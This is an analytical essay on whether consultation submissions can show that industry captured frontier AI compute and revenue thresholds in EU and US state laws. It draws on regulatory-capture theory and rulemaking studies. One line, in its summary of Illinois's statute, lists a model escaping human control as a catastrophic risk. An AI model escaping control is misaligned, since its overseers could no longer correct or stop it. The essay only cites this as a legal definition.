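# Reading consultation submissions for evidence that industry captured frontier AI risk thresholds

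## Thresholds, consultations and the claim of capture

Frontier AI risk thresholds determine which AI models, and which of the companies that build them, fall under a safety law. "Frontier" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Legislators fear that a few of these models could contribute to mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they want extra duties for those few without putting the same duties on every chatbot and research project. The Center for Data Innovation argued in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a threshold that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models. But dangerous models can fall outside the law if the threshold is too narrow.

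Where a threshold is set determines who pays for testing, reporting and audits, so companies have a reason to care about it. Governments often invite written submissions from companies and anyone else before they set or change a threshold. When the submissions are published, a reader can count how many came from industry and compare the requests with the final text. The question is whether these submissions can support the claim that industry captured the threshold.

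### Compute, capability and revenue

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an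 alert from a panel of scientists.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do when tested. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on the Illinois General Assembly's site, requires large developers from 2028 to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The legislature defined the harm, but each developer sets its own capability thresholds. Developers therefore have no need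 to lobby over those thresholds, and consultation files will show little of how they chose them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which applies to the developer. The state code, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has stricter duties.

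New York and Illinois have since adopted the same scheme as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and then an amendment that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three states' threshold definitions materially identical.

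| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for stricter duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | none | in force |
| California | 10^26 operations | 500 million dollars a year | in force |
| New York | 10^26 operations | 500 million dollars a year | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations | 500 million dollars a year | takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

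The same threshold can matter more to a company in one state than in another because the duties it triggers differ. Only Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with revenue just under 500 million dollars therefore has more to lose if Illinois lowers its revenue threshold than if California does.

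A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. It is therefore hard to tell whether a request for a higher threshold is meant to weaken the rule or to keep it limited to frontier models.

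Thresholds may come to matter less in California. In November 2026 the Governor's office announced recommendations that include baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals have not changed the law.

### How a consultation works and what the public can see

The most formal version of consultation is American notice and comment, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule publishes a notice that names its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues, as set out in the National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Anyone may then send in written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider them, and it publishes the final rule with a short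 statement of its basis and purpose.

An agency can consider a comment without acting on it. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, reviewing decades of research, writes that the public has a legal right to participate in rulemaking but no right to influence it (*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, 2019, the standard short guide). Since the 1970s, however, the courts have required agencies to explain their reasoning, and an agency that fails to respond properly to comments risks having a court overturn its rule. Outsiders therefore have an unusually good record: a dated draft, the comments (which agencies usually post on regulations.gov), a final text, and an official explanation of what changed.

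The record is incomplete because the Act exempts policy statements and interpretative rules, and an agency can skip the procedure for good cause. Yackee also reports that lobbyists and officials often talk off the record before the draft appears.

Researchers studying AI thresholds face a more basic difficulty because legislatures wrote all four sets of numbers in the table into statutes, without notice and comment. The record of legislative bargaining consists of successive bills, hearings and letters to committees, and legislators don't have to answer the letters. New York may still produce a rulemaking file, since its act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

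California has built something in between. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the three definitions. The statute directs the department to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities";
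- whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it;
- how simple that determination is;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

The list of stakeholders does not name civil-society groups, although the word "including" leaves room for them and the department opened its online form to any interested individual or organisation. The form had a separate field for each definition, and the department committed to review only responses received before 1 June 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish all responses under the submitters' names but does not commit it to publishing them. The form did not accept confidential or proprietary information, so a company that wanted to argue from its own training plans had to do so in general terms or somewhere else.

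The European Union has no general statute like the American one. The Commission consults under its own guidelines, usually through an online questionnaire or a call for feedback on a draft. It normally publishes the contributions on its main consultation website, with names unless the contributor has asked to stay anonymous, but for narrower, targeted consultations it may publish only a summary. Written submissions are also one input among several. The Commission prepared its guidelines on general-purpose models through a public consultation, but it also drew on a pool of outside experts who worked on how to classify such models between September 2024 and June 2025, according to its in-house research service, the JRC (2025). The AI Act also has a standing Advisory Forum, whose members elected one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial views in November 2026, as Uuk (2026) reported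 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the figure of 10^25 through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, without reopening the Act itself.

### Influence and capture

People who complain about lobbying tend to use "influence" and "capture" as if they meant the same thing. Influence is a change in a rule that would not have happened without a group's action. Suppose a draft rule counts training compute in a way that no outsider could check, a company points this out, and the regulator rewrites the clause. The company has had influence, and the public may well be better off.

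Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process, or the outcome of one, in which an industry turns the rules that bind it away from the public's interest and towards its own. This must happen "consistently or repeatedly" and through the industry's own "intent and action". The definition covers both the writing of a law and its application, so it fits a statutory threshold as well as an agency's rule.

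Someone who alleges capture therefore has to establish three things besides influence. The first is that the change harmed the public interest, which requires an account of where the threshold ought to be. The second is that industry pushed for the change knowingly. The third is that the pattern is consistent or repeated, which is hard to show from a single threshold decision. Carpenter later turned these requirements into practical tests.

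The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for California's yearly review, because the statute states that the compute figure should identify models at the frontier and the revenue figure should identify well-resourced developers. A recommendation that clearly missed those aims would count as a departure. The approach works much less well for the original figures, because if companies shaped the statute, it cannot be a neutral standard for judging what they did.

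Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high standard of proof for capture, because they think observers diagnose it far too readily. They criticize inferring capture from the fact that an industry benefited. Every regulation moves money around, as they quote the economist Roger Noll to show, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also criticize inferring capture from motive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railroads. He predicted that the Commission would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the Commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected. Similarly,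 a company's submission to a consultation is good evidence of what the company wanted, but not of what the regulator did about it.

Some scholars would set a lower bar. At a panel that The Regulatory Review described in *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued that agencies' frequent adoption of rules that favour the firms they regulate "raises at least an inference of capture". Carpenter, on the same panel, said that one good marker of an uncaptured system is that industry has no advantages in notice and comment. These views lend credible support to treating a lopsided file as at least a warning sign.

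Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, special interests have made the rule less valuable, but the public is still better off with it than with no rule at all. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. If lobbying doubles a compute threshold but the law still covers the most dangerous models and misses a few that it should have caught, the capture is weak. If the new threshold excludes every existing model, and legislators believe they have dealt with the problem because the law is on the books, the capture is strong. The distinction depends on how well the rule serves the public, and Carpenter and Moss accept that capture could still be weak even if a regulator acted wholly in the industry's interest.

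They also distinguish capture by its direction. Corrosive capture makes a rule less strict or less costly for the firms under it, while entry-barrier capture makes regulation stricter to keep competitors out. Most complaints about AI thresholds concern the corrosive kind, but a low threshold that burdened small rivals more than a market leader could be entry-barrier capture.

### The inference under test

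The usual argument from a consultation file to a finding of capture has four steps:

1. The firms with the most at stake ask for weaker rules.
2. Those firms and their trade associations dominate the submissions.
3. The threshold then moves their way.
4. Therefore industry captured the threshold.

Each step in the claim of capture needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether the firms with the most at stake ask for weaker rules, an analyst predicts, before reading the submissions, which way each firm should want the threshold to move, given its models, revenue and rivals. Published research on lobbying helps inform these predictions. The analyst then codes what each submission requests and compares it with the prediction.

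Checking whether industry dominates the consultation submissions requires a count and a rule for categorizing submitters. The totals can depend on whether a think tank with corporate donors or a university laboratory with a company grant is classified as industry.

Researchers can tell whether the threshold moved toward industry's position by comparing the coded requests with successive drafts. Political scientists call the resulting measure preference attainment, meaning how close the final rule comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause.

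Showing capture further requires searching outside the consultation file for meetings, draft language and other contacts that produced no submission. It also requires comparing capture with other explanations for the same change in the threshold, such as a persuasive technical argument, pressure from another government, or a decision officials had made before the consultation opened.

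## What research on lobbying in rulemaking leads one to expect

Economists have asked since the 1960s which groups lobby and what they get for it. Political scientists later tested the answers on American draft rules by counting who commented and comparing their requests with the final text. Their studies cover banks, power plants and transport, not AI, but anyone who treats a consultation dominated by industry submissions as a sign of capture is relying on them.

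### Why firms take part and most of the public does not

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. A cleaner river benefits everyone who lives beside it, including those who did nothing to get it cleaned, and one resident's letter is unlikely to change the outcome. A self-interested resident therefore leaves the work to others, and if all the residents reason this way, nobody does it. Three factories that discharge into the same river are more likely to organise, because each has enough at stake to justify the effort and can easily see whether the other two are contributing.

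In *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson calls one typical result of group effort the "exploitation of the great by the small". The member with the most to gain contributes most of the effort, and the smaller members benefit without contributing. An AI consultation could therefore contain a long submission from one large developer and nothing from several smaller ones that want the same thing.

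The law professor Richard Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical air quality rule that brings $3 billion of benefits to 300 million people and costs ten firms $1 billion in total. The benefits are three times the costs, but each person has only $10 at stake, while each firm has $100 million. It makes no sense for a member of the public to spend more than $10 on understanding the rule. A firm can spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants and still be $90 million better off if the agency drops the rule.

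The reasoning fits in one line. A firm lobbies if

Δp × s > c

where s is the firm's stake, Δp is how much its effort raises the chance of the outcome it wants, and c is the cost of the effort. In Pierce's example, lobbying that shifts the odds by one percentage point is worth a million dollars to a firm and ten cents to a citizen. If a rule costs an industry C in total, and the cost falls evenly on n firms, each firm's stake is C/n. For the same total cost, then, firms lobby hardest when few of them share it.

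This implies that a draft AI threshold affects who writes in. Suppose one compute threshold would cover five developers and cost each of them 20 million dollars, while a lower one would cover 200 developers and cost each half a million. The industry pays 100 million either way. The higher threshold should produce a few very thorough submissions, and the lower one should produce many short ones, or a single submission from a trade association. If the 200 developers write separately, a simple count would make the industry look more active under the lower threshold, although each firm has much less reason to lobby.

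Olson's theory explains who takes part. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) goes further and argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He said firms want subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices from the state, and offer political parties votes and resources in return. Stigler regarded rules that hurt an industry as exceptions. His theory is therefore mostly about entry-barrier capture, not corrosive capture.

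One of Stigler's tests concerns numerical limits in state law. By the early 1930s every American state restricted the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler predicted that the limits would follow the interests of the groups involved. States with many farm trucks would allow heavier trucks because farmers would insist on it. States where railroads carried freight over long distances would also set higher limits, because trucks competed mainly on short hauls. So would states with good roads, because heavy trucks would do less damage there. Across the 48 states, the three factors together accounted for half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. An extra 100 miles in the average railroad haul was associated with a four-wheel limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

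This is suggestive, but it shows only that the limits matched the interests. Stigler had no general measure of what the railroads had asked for, and road damage is a good public reason for a weight limit. The clearest sign of railroad involvement was in the laws of Texas and Louisiana, which set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. That distinction has no safety rationale. An odd exception in an AI threshold might likewise be better evidence of industry influence than the threshold's level.

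Stigler's second test, on which occupations won licensing laws, gave results he described as "not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists the most famous sentence in his article first among the article's weaknesses, because the sentence claims too much. People now cite the article mainly for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he didn't use the phrase in it.

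The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support and can get it from more than one group. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a price p, and support M depends on that price and on the industry's profit π. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and it rises with profit. The regulator does best where

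∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

The first term is negative and ∂M/∂π is positive, so dπ/dp must be positive, which means a higher price would still raise profit. The regulator therefore sets the price below the one the industry would choose, and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

If officials set a compute threshold instead of a price, developers gain and worried voters lose as the threshold rises, and officials settle on a level between what the two groups want. A final threshold slightly above the draft is then normal politics. It fits a regulator balancing several groups at least as well as one that a single industry controls.

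### What researchers found in the comments

The early studies gave Stigler little support. Marissa Golden (1998) found little advantage for business in rulemaking, and so did David Nixon and colleagues (2002), who studied comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. In the review mentioned earlier, Yackee counts Golden among the scholars who think that agencies make few if any major changes after the draft appears. If these scholars are right, a comment file can provide little evidence for or against influence, because the agency made the important decisions before it received the comments.

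Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found instead that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and other commenters did not. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They also found that the influence of business grew as its share of the comments grew, which is the main scholarly support for treating the mix of commenters in a consultation file as evidence.

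Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) used a similar set of 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. According to her review, coders read each comment along with the draft and final rules. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and how much the rule as a whole changed between the draft and final versions. They also noted the main changes each commenter requested and whether the agency made them. Yackee found that the rules mostly moved in the direction commenters wanted.

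In these studies, "influence" means a correlation across rules, which is weaker than the causal sense defined earlier. At least two explanations fit the finding that business does better when it sends more of the comments. Officials who hear from nobody else may come to see the problem as the industry does. Or business may send most of the comments mainly on technical rules that few other people care about, where it asks for corrections that any agency would accept. Only the first explanation would suggest capture, and the correlation can't distinguish between them.

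Yackee and Yackee did not conclude that business had captured rulemaking. In a later study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, also covered in Yackee's review, business took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules but did not dominate. Yackee thought state and local officials may have protected the department against capture because their comments gave it other information. An analyst who sorts submissions only into industry and civil society would miss the officials' possible role.

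*Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) examines an earlier stage, when outsiders petition an agency to start work on a rule. Walters followed every petition to three federal agencies from 2000 to early 2016. By some measures, business petitioned more often than public interest groups and individuals, but the agencies were largely even-handed. Business succeeded mostly with technical requests to update or soften existing rules, and the agencies largely ignored ambitious petitions. Walters found little evidence of capture, even though granting petitions would have been an easy way for agencies to give business what it wanted.

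### Wealth, expertise and the Dodd-Frank rules

The largest study of this kind covers rules written under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies wrote under the Act up to 2018. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure, and compared those organisations with about 27,000 similar ones that had not commented.

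Organisations that commented were much richer than those that did not. Non-profits that commented had average assets of $98 million, against $9 million for those that did not. For credit unions, the averages were $675 million and $183 million. The profit motive also mattered. Twelve percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of other non-profits. Among banks with about $1 billion in assets, the modelled chance of commenting was 29 percent for a commercial bank and 12 percent for a non-profit savings association. These results are roughly what Olson's theory implies, and they hold among organisations of the same type, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared business with everyone else.

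The researchers measured success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the draft. Richer companies did better on this measure, although the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Expertise seems to be the reason, because the sophistication of a company's comments explained much of the relationship between its wealth and its success. Each additional legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words of shared text, and ten more technical terms with about one more word. Campaign donations and spending on lobbyists did not explain a significant share of the relationship, and non-profits with more volunteers had no more success than those with fewer.

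The measure has weaknesses, some of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. An agency and a commenter may both have copied a passage from somewhere else. The agency also discusses the comments in the final rule's preamble, so quoting an argument at length to reject it could raise the commenter's score. The analysis of expertise rests on assumptions that its authors say may not hold. Earlier work on SEC rules had produced mixed results. One study linked spending on lobbying to whether the agency cited an organisation by name, while another found no relation between a commenter's resources and the changes it obtained.

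Civil society groups can also score highly on this measure. Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, was among the five highest-scoring commenters. It argued that a rule on banks' investments should also cover the investments of their top employees, and the SEC changed the rule accordingly. The comment called for stricter regulation and was as specific as those from the companies the group opposed. A table that counts submissions by type of commenter would give it the same weight as a two-line email.

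The number of submissions differs most from the amount of useful content in them when advocacy groups ask their supporters to send form letters. Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) studied 1,049 of these mass-comment campaigns on 22 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the summary in *Policy Influence*, a chapter on public pressure campaigns, the EPA was more likely to refer to organisations' detailed comments than to form letters. Several of its changes, such as which businesses a rule covered and when it took effect, also matched the detailed comments better. Balla and colleagues concluded that legal requirements outweigh political pressure when an agency decides what to answer.

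The chapter objects to this comparison because the same organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that collects form letters to strengthen the lawyers' position. The chapter therefore compares whole coalitions, and still finds little evidence that mass campaigns directly helped them to win. Coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. A file with thousands of letters from the public may thus be no harder for an industry to overcome than one with a dozen good comments from its critics.

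### How composition can tilt a rule without favouritism

Most of these studies test whether agencies favour business commenters, but how often agencies grant requests from any commenter also matters. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least 100 million dollars, from seven agencies. The agencies made changes on 42 percent of the 708 separate issues raised in comments, though the rate depended heavily on what the commenter wanted.

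| Type of comment | Share with which the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Clarify the wording | 54% |
| Make the rule less strict | 41% |
| Make the rule stricter | 35% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal objection | 14% |

Shapiro treats the difference in success rates between requests for stricter and looser rules as unimportant. Whether one commenter or several had raised an issue also made no difference to an agency's decision. But nearly equal success rates can still produce mostly weakening changes if most requests are for a looser rule. Suppose that commenters make 80 requests for a looser rule and 20 for a stricter one. At Shapiro's rates, the agency grants about 33 of the 80 and 7 of the 20, so 82 percent of its changes weaken the rule.

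Real figures from the EPA look much like this. Pierce reports a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in which regulated firms and their representatives sent an average of 81 percent of the detailed comments. Supporters of stricter rules sent 4 percent of all comments, and none in most of the 90 cases. Of the changes that the EPA made in response to comments, 83 percent weakened the rule. Pierce sees this as evidence that the process is strongly biased towards regulated firms. The outcome did favour them, but an agency that judged every request on equal terms could have produced a similar figure. The figures match the invented example partly by luck, since one comment can contain many requests.

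The mix of submitters therefore matters most when a rule has many separate parts. The side that makes more requests gets more of them granted, so the rule moves toward its position. This effect may explain part of what Yackee and Yackee found. The shift could harm the public even if no official favoured the industry.

Shapiro also suggests that an agency may propose more than it expects to keep, so that it can appear responsive when people complain. A regulator that wanted a compute threshold of 10^26 could publish a draft at 10^25 and then raise it when companies object. Comparing the draft with the final text would show a tenfold move towards the industry, even though the regulator got the threshold it wanted.

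### What carries over to AI thresholds

The findings on participation should apply well to frontier AI thresholds, because only a few companies train models near them, each has a lot at stake, and the subject is technical. Olson's theory predicts that industry will send most of the detailed submissions on almost any rule that imposes large costs on a few firms, whether or not they go on to capture it. Finding this pattern therefore shows that the conditions for influence were present. Finding few industry submissions would be more informative, because it would suggest that industry was content with the draft or was making its case elsewhere.

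The findings on success are harder to apply because a threshold is a single number. The rules Shapiro studied raised an average of 59 issues each, while California's form asked about three definitions. If 80 submissions request a higher compute threshold and 20 a lower one, the department can't grant 33 of the first and 7 of the second. It makes one decision, so the effect of sheer numbers disappears. The text measure from the Dodd-Frank study doesn't work here at all, because a change from 10^25 to 10^26 alters one digit and leaves no ten-word phrase to match to a submission.

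Another difficulty is that Yackee and Yackee found a tendency across more than 30 rules, which is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that rules move towards business in six cases out of ten when business dominates the comments, and in four out of ten when the comments are mixed. Even if the comments caused the whole difference, they would explain only two of the six changes. Someone with one set of comments dominated by business and one change in industry's favour cannot tell whether the case is one of those two.

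Most of the American rules in these samples were also obscure, whereas legislators have argued over AI thresholds and chosen the figures themselves. Comments probably have less influence as a result. Yackee's study of 40 rules found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, and agencies responded less to comments when Congress had given them clear instructions. But industry can influence legislators too. Carpenter and colleagues note that political spending may still have large effects at earlier stages than the one they studied, and Stigler's theory was about laws that parties pass in return for support. A researcher who examined only the submissions on a state AI bill could miss the more important route of influence.

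American agencies also have legal reasons to take comments seriously, and most bodies writing AI thresholds lack those reasons. A company that submits a detailed comment may later sue. Pierce explains that courts always let a regulated firm challenge a rule that costs it money, but often refuse to hear people who would have benefited from a rule the agency dropped. California's legislature faces no such risk when it ignores a letter, so on this point the American studies probably overstate what a submission can achieve.

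These studies may understate how much a text can change. American courts require the draft of a rule to foreshadow the final version, which encourages agencies to settle the main issues before publishing the draft, often after private meetings with industry. A legislature can completely rewrite a bill between versions. Any rules from New York's new AI office would produce records much closer to those in these studies.

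The Dodd-Frank rules do include one threshold that closely resembles a revenue threshold. The Act limited the fees that banks could charge on debit cards but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks commented anyway, because they depended more on the fees than large banks did and expected the capped price to become the norm for the whole market. Their association asked the Federal Reserve, which was writing the rule, to make card networks keep a separate, higher rate for exempt banks, but the Federal Reserve did not do so. A count of business submissions would have put small and large banks on the same side, although the threshold led them to want different things.

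## Predicting which way each firm wants the threshold to move

In the debit card case, a threshold gave small and large banks opposing interests. A compute threshold can divide AI developers in the same way. Raising it exempts some companies from a rule, and those still covered may not want their rivals exempted. An analyst therefore needs a separate prediction for each firm, written down before reading any submissions, because "industry wants weaker rules" is too coarse.

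It matters that the prediction comes before reading the submission, because self-interest can explain almost any request after the fact. A large developer's request for a higher threshold can be explained as an attempt to escape the rule, and a request for a lower one as an attempt to burden its competitors. Someone who looks for a motive only after seeing the request will almost always find a selfish one, so almost every file will look like capture. A correct prediction made in advance is some evidence of self-interest because it could have been wrong.

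### An invented example

Suppose a rule applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold, and those above a revenue threshold have stricter duties. Firm A's largest training run used 5×10^26 FLOP, firm B's 8×10^25 and firm C's 2×10^25. All three earn billions of dollars a year. Firm D has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP but earns only 300 million dollars a year. These figures are illustrative.

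| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 | still covered | freed | freed | still covered |
| Compute threshold rises again, to 10^27 | freed | already free | already free | freed |
| Instead, compute stays at 10^26 and the revenue threshold rises from 100 to 500 million dollars | no change | already free | already free | freed from the stricter duties |

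A firm has a direct interest in a change to the threshold only if it would move the threshold past the firm's own models. Firms with models near the threshold therefore have the strongest direct interest. If the choice were between 10^25 and 3×10^25, only C would have much reason to argue about it.

A also has an indirect interest, because it competes with the firms that the change would free. Let c be the yearly cost of the duties to A, and b the business that A loses to each rival that no longer has to pay for them. A's gain from a change is

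c (if the change frees A) − b × (number of rivals freed)

Suppose c is 20 million dollars and b is 3 million. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 frees two rivals and costs A 6 million. Raising it to 10^27 frees A and all three rivals, and A gains 11 million. A should oppose the smaller increase and support the larger one. An analyst who recorded only whether A was for or against a higher threshold would see its position as inconsistent.

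B's relief may not last long, because its next model will probably be bigger. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have exempted all but a handful of them, but it would exempt only a third of the 357 models projected to be above 10^25 by 2030. So a firm that keeps training larger models should care less about one increase than about whether the threshold keeps rising.

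How a rule counts compute can matter as much as the threshold itself. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds predate reasoning models and would have missed them. These models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the initial training. Suppose B used 8×10^25 FLOP for initial training and another 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. California counts both, so B's total is 1.2×10^26 and the law covers it. B could avoid coverage without a higher threshold by getting the state to count only the initial training.

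Developers often keep their training compute secret, so an analyst may have to rely on outside estimates. If the plausible range for a firm's largest model includes the proposed threshold, the prediction for that firm should be "unclear".

### Why a large firm may support a strict rule

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from something that makes its own business more expensive. Suppose a rule raises the firm's average cost by ΔAC. It also raises its rivals' costs, so they supply less, and the price at which the firm can sell its current output q rises by Δp. The firm's profit changes by

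(Δp − ΔAC) × q

The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It may do better still by adjusting its output.

Many of the duties attached to AI thresholds impose largely fixed costs. A $20 million audit costs 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, and almost 7 percent for firm D. A fixed cost doesn't make each additional sale more expensive, so it may not change what D charges. It is more likely to help a large firm by discouraging rivals from entering the market or training a model above the threshold.

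A firm that wants to burden smaller rivals can be expected to ask for a low compute threshold and oppose exemptions based on revenue. If it asks for strict duties but wants small companies exempted, it gives up most of its advantage over smaller rivals. It could still gain over rivals of its own size that are less prepared for the duties.

The economist Bruce Yandle described another route in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support a law that the bootleggers also wanted. In an AI consultation, safety groups and a large developer might similarly ask for the same threshold. The details they disagree on are more informative than their agreement, which would not show that the developer shares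 the groups' motives or that the groups are working for the developer.

A company may also support a mild law to avoid a stricter one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed a law to forestall the initiative, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. A company that wrote in favour of such a law would look like a supporter of regulation, although it might have preferred no law. The analyst has to compare each request with the rule the company expected to face otherwise.

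Finally, a company's leaders may believe the technology is dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as his reason for wanting binding rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for detailed legislation, so Anthropic asked for transparency. The company later supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. He says the risks are now clear, especially in cybersecurity, and that governments should be able to block dangerous models much as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft.

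### Is safety advocacy by developers self-serving?

Dickinson thinks calls for regulation from large technology companies deserve suspicion. Legislators know less than the companies about the technology and how people use it, so they turn to the companies for advice. The companies then recommend standards close to their internal practices, which competitors with fewer resources or a different technical approach will struggle to meet. In this way, he argues, they "convert public fears into private moats". When Amodei's essay appeared in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

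Anthropic's proposed thresholds are a partial reply. In its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws. But the revenue and spending test exempts most start-ups, so the lower threshold mainly adds large companies whose models are behind the frontier. In the example, it would add B and C but not D, unless D spent more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development.

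In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a much lower revenue threshold. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the proposal covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Raising the revenue figure to $500 million exempted some smaller companies, but not one as large as Anthropic. A firm trying to raise small rivals' costs should have favored the lower figure.

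This reply does not address the possible effect on large rivals. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and reports on its models, so a duty to publish them costs it less than it costs a company starting from nothing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act has also required testing, risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting for models with systemic risk since August 2025. An American threshold of 10^25 would therefore add less to the costs of developers that sell in the European Union than to the costs of a developer that stays out of Europe. The analyst should estimate the additional cost of a rule to each firm, not its total cost.

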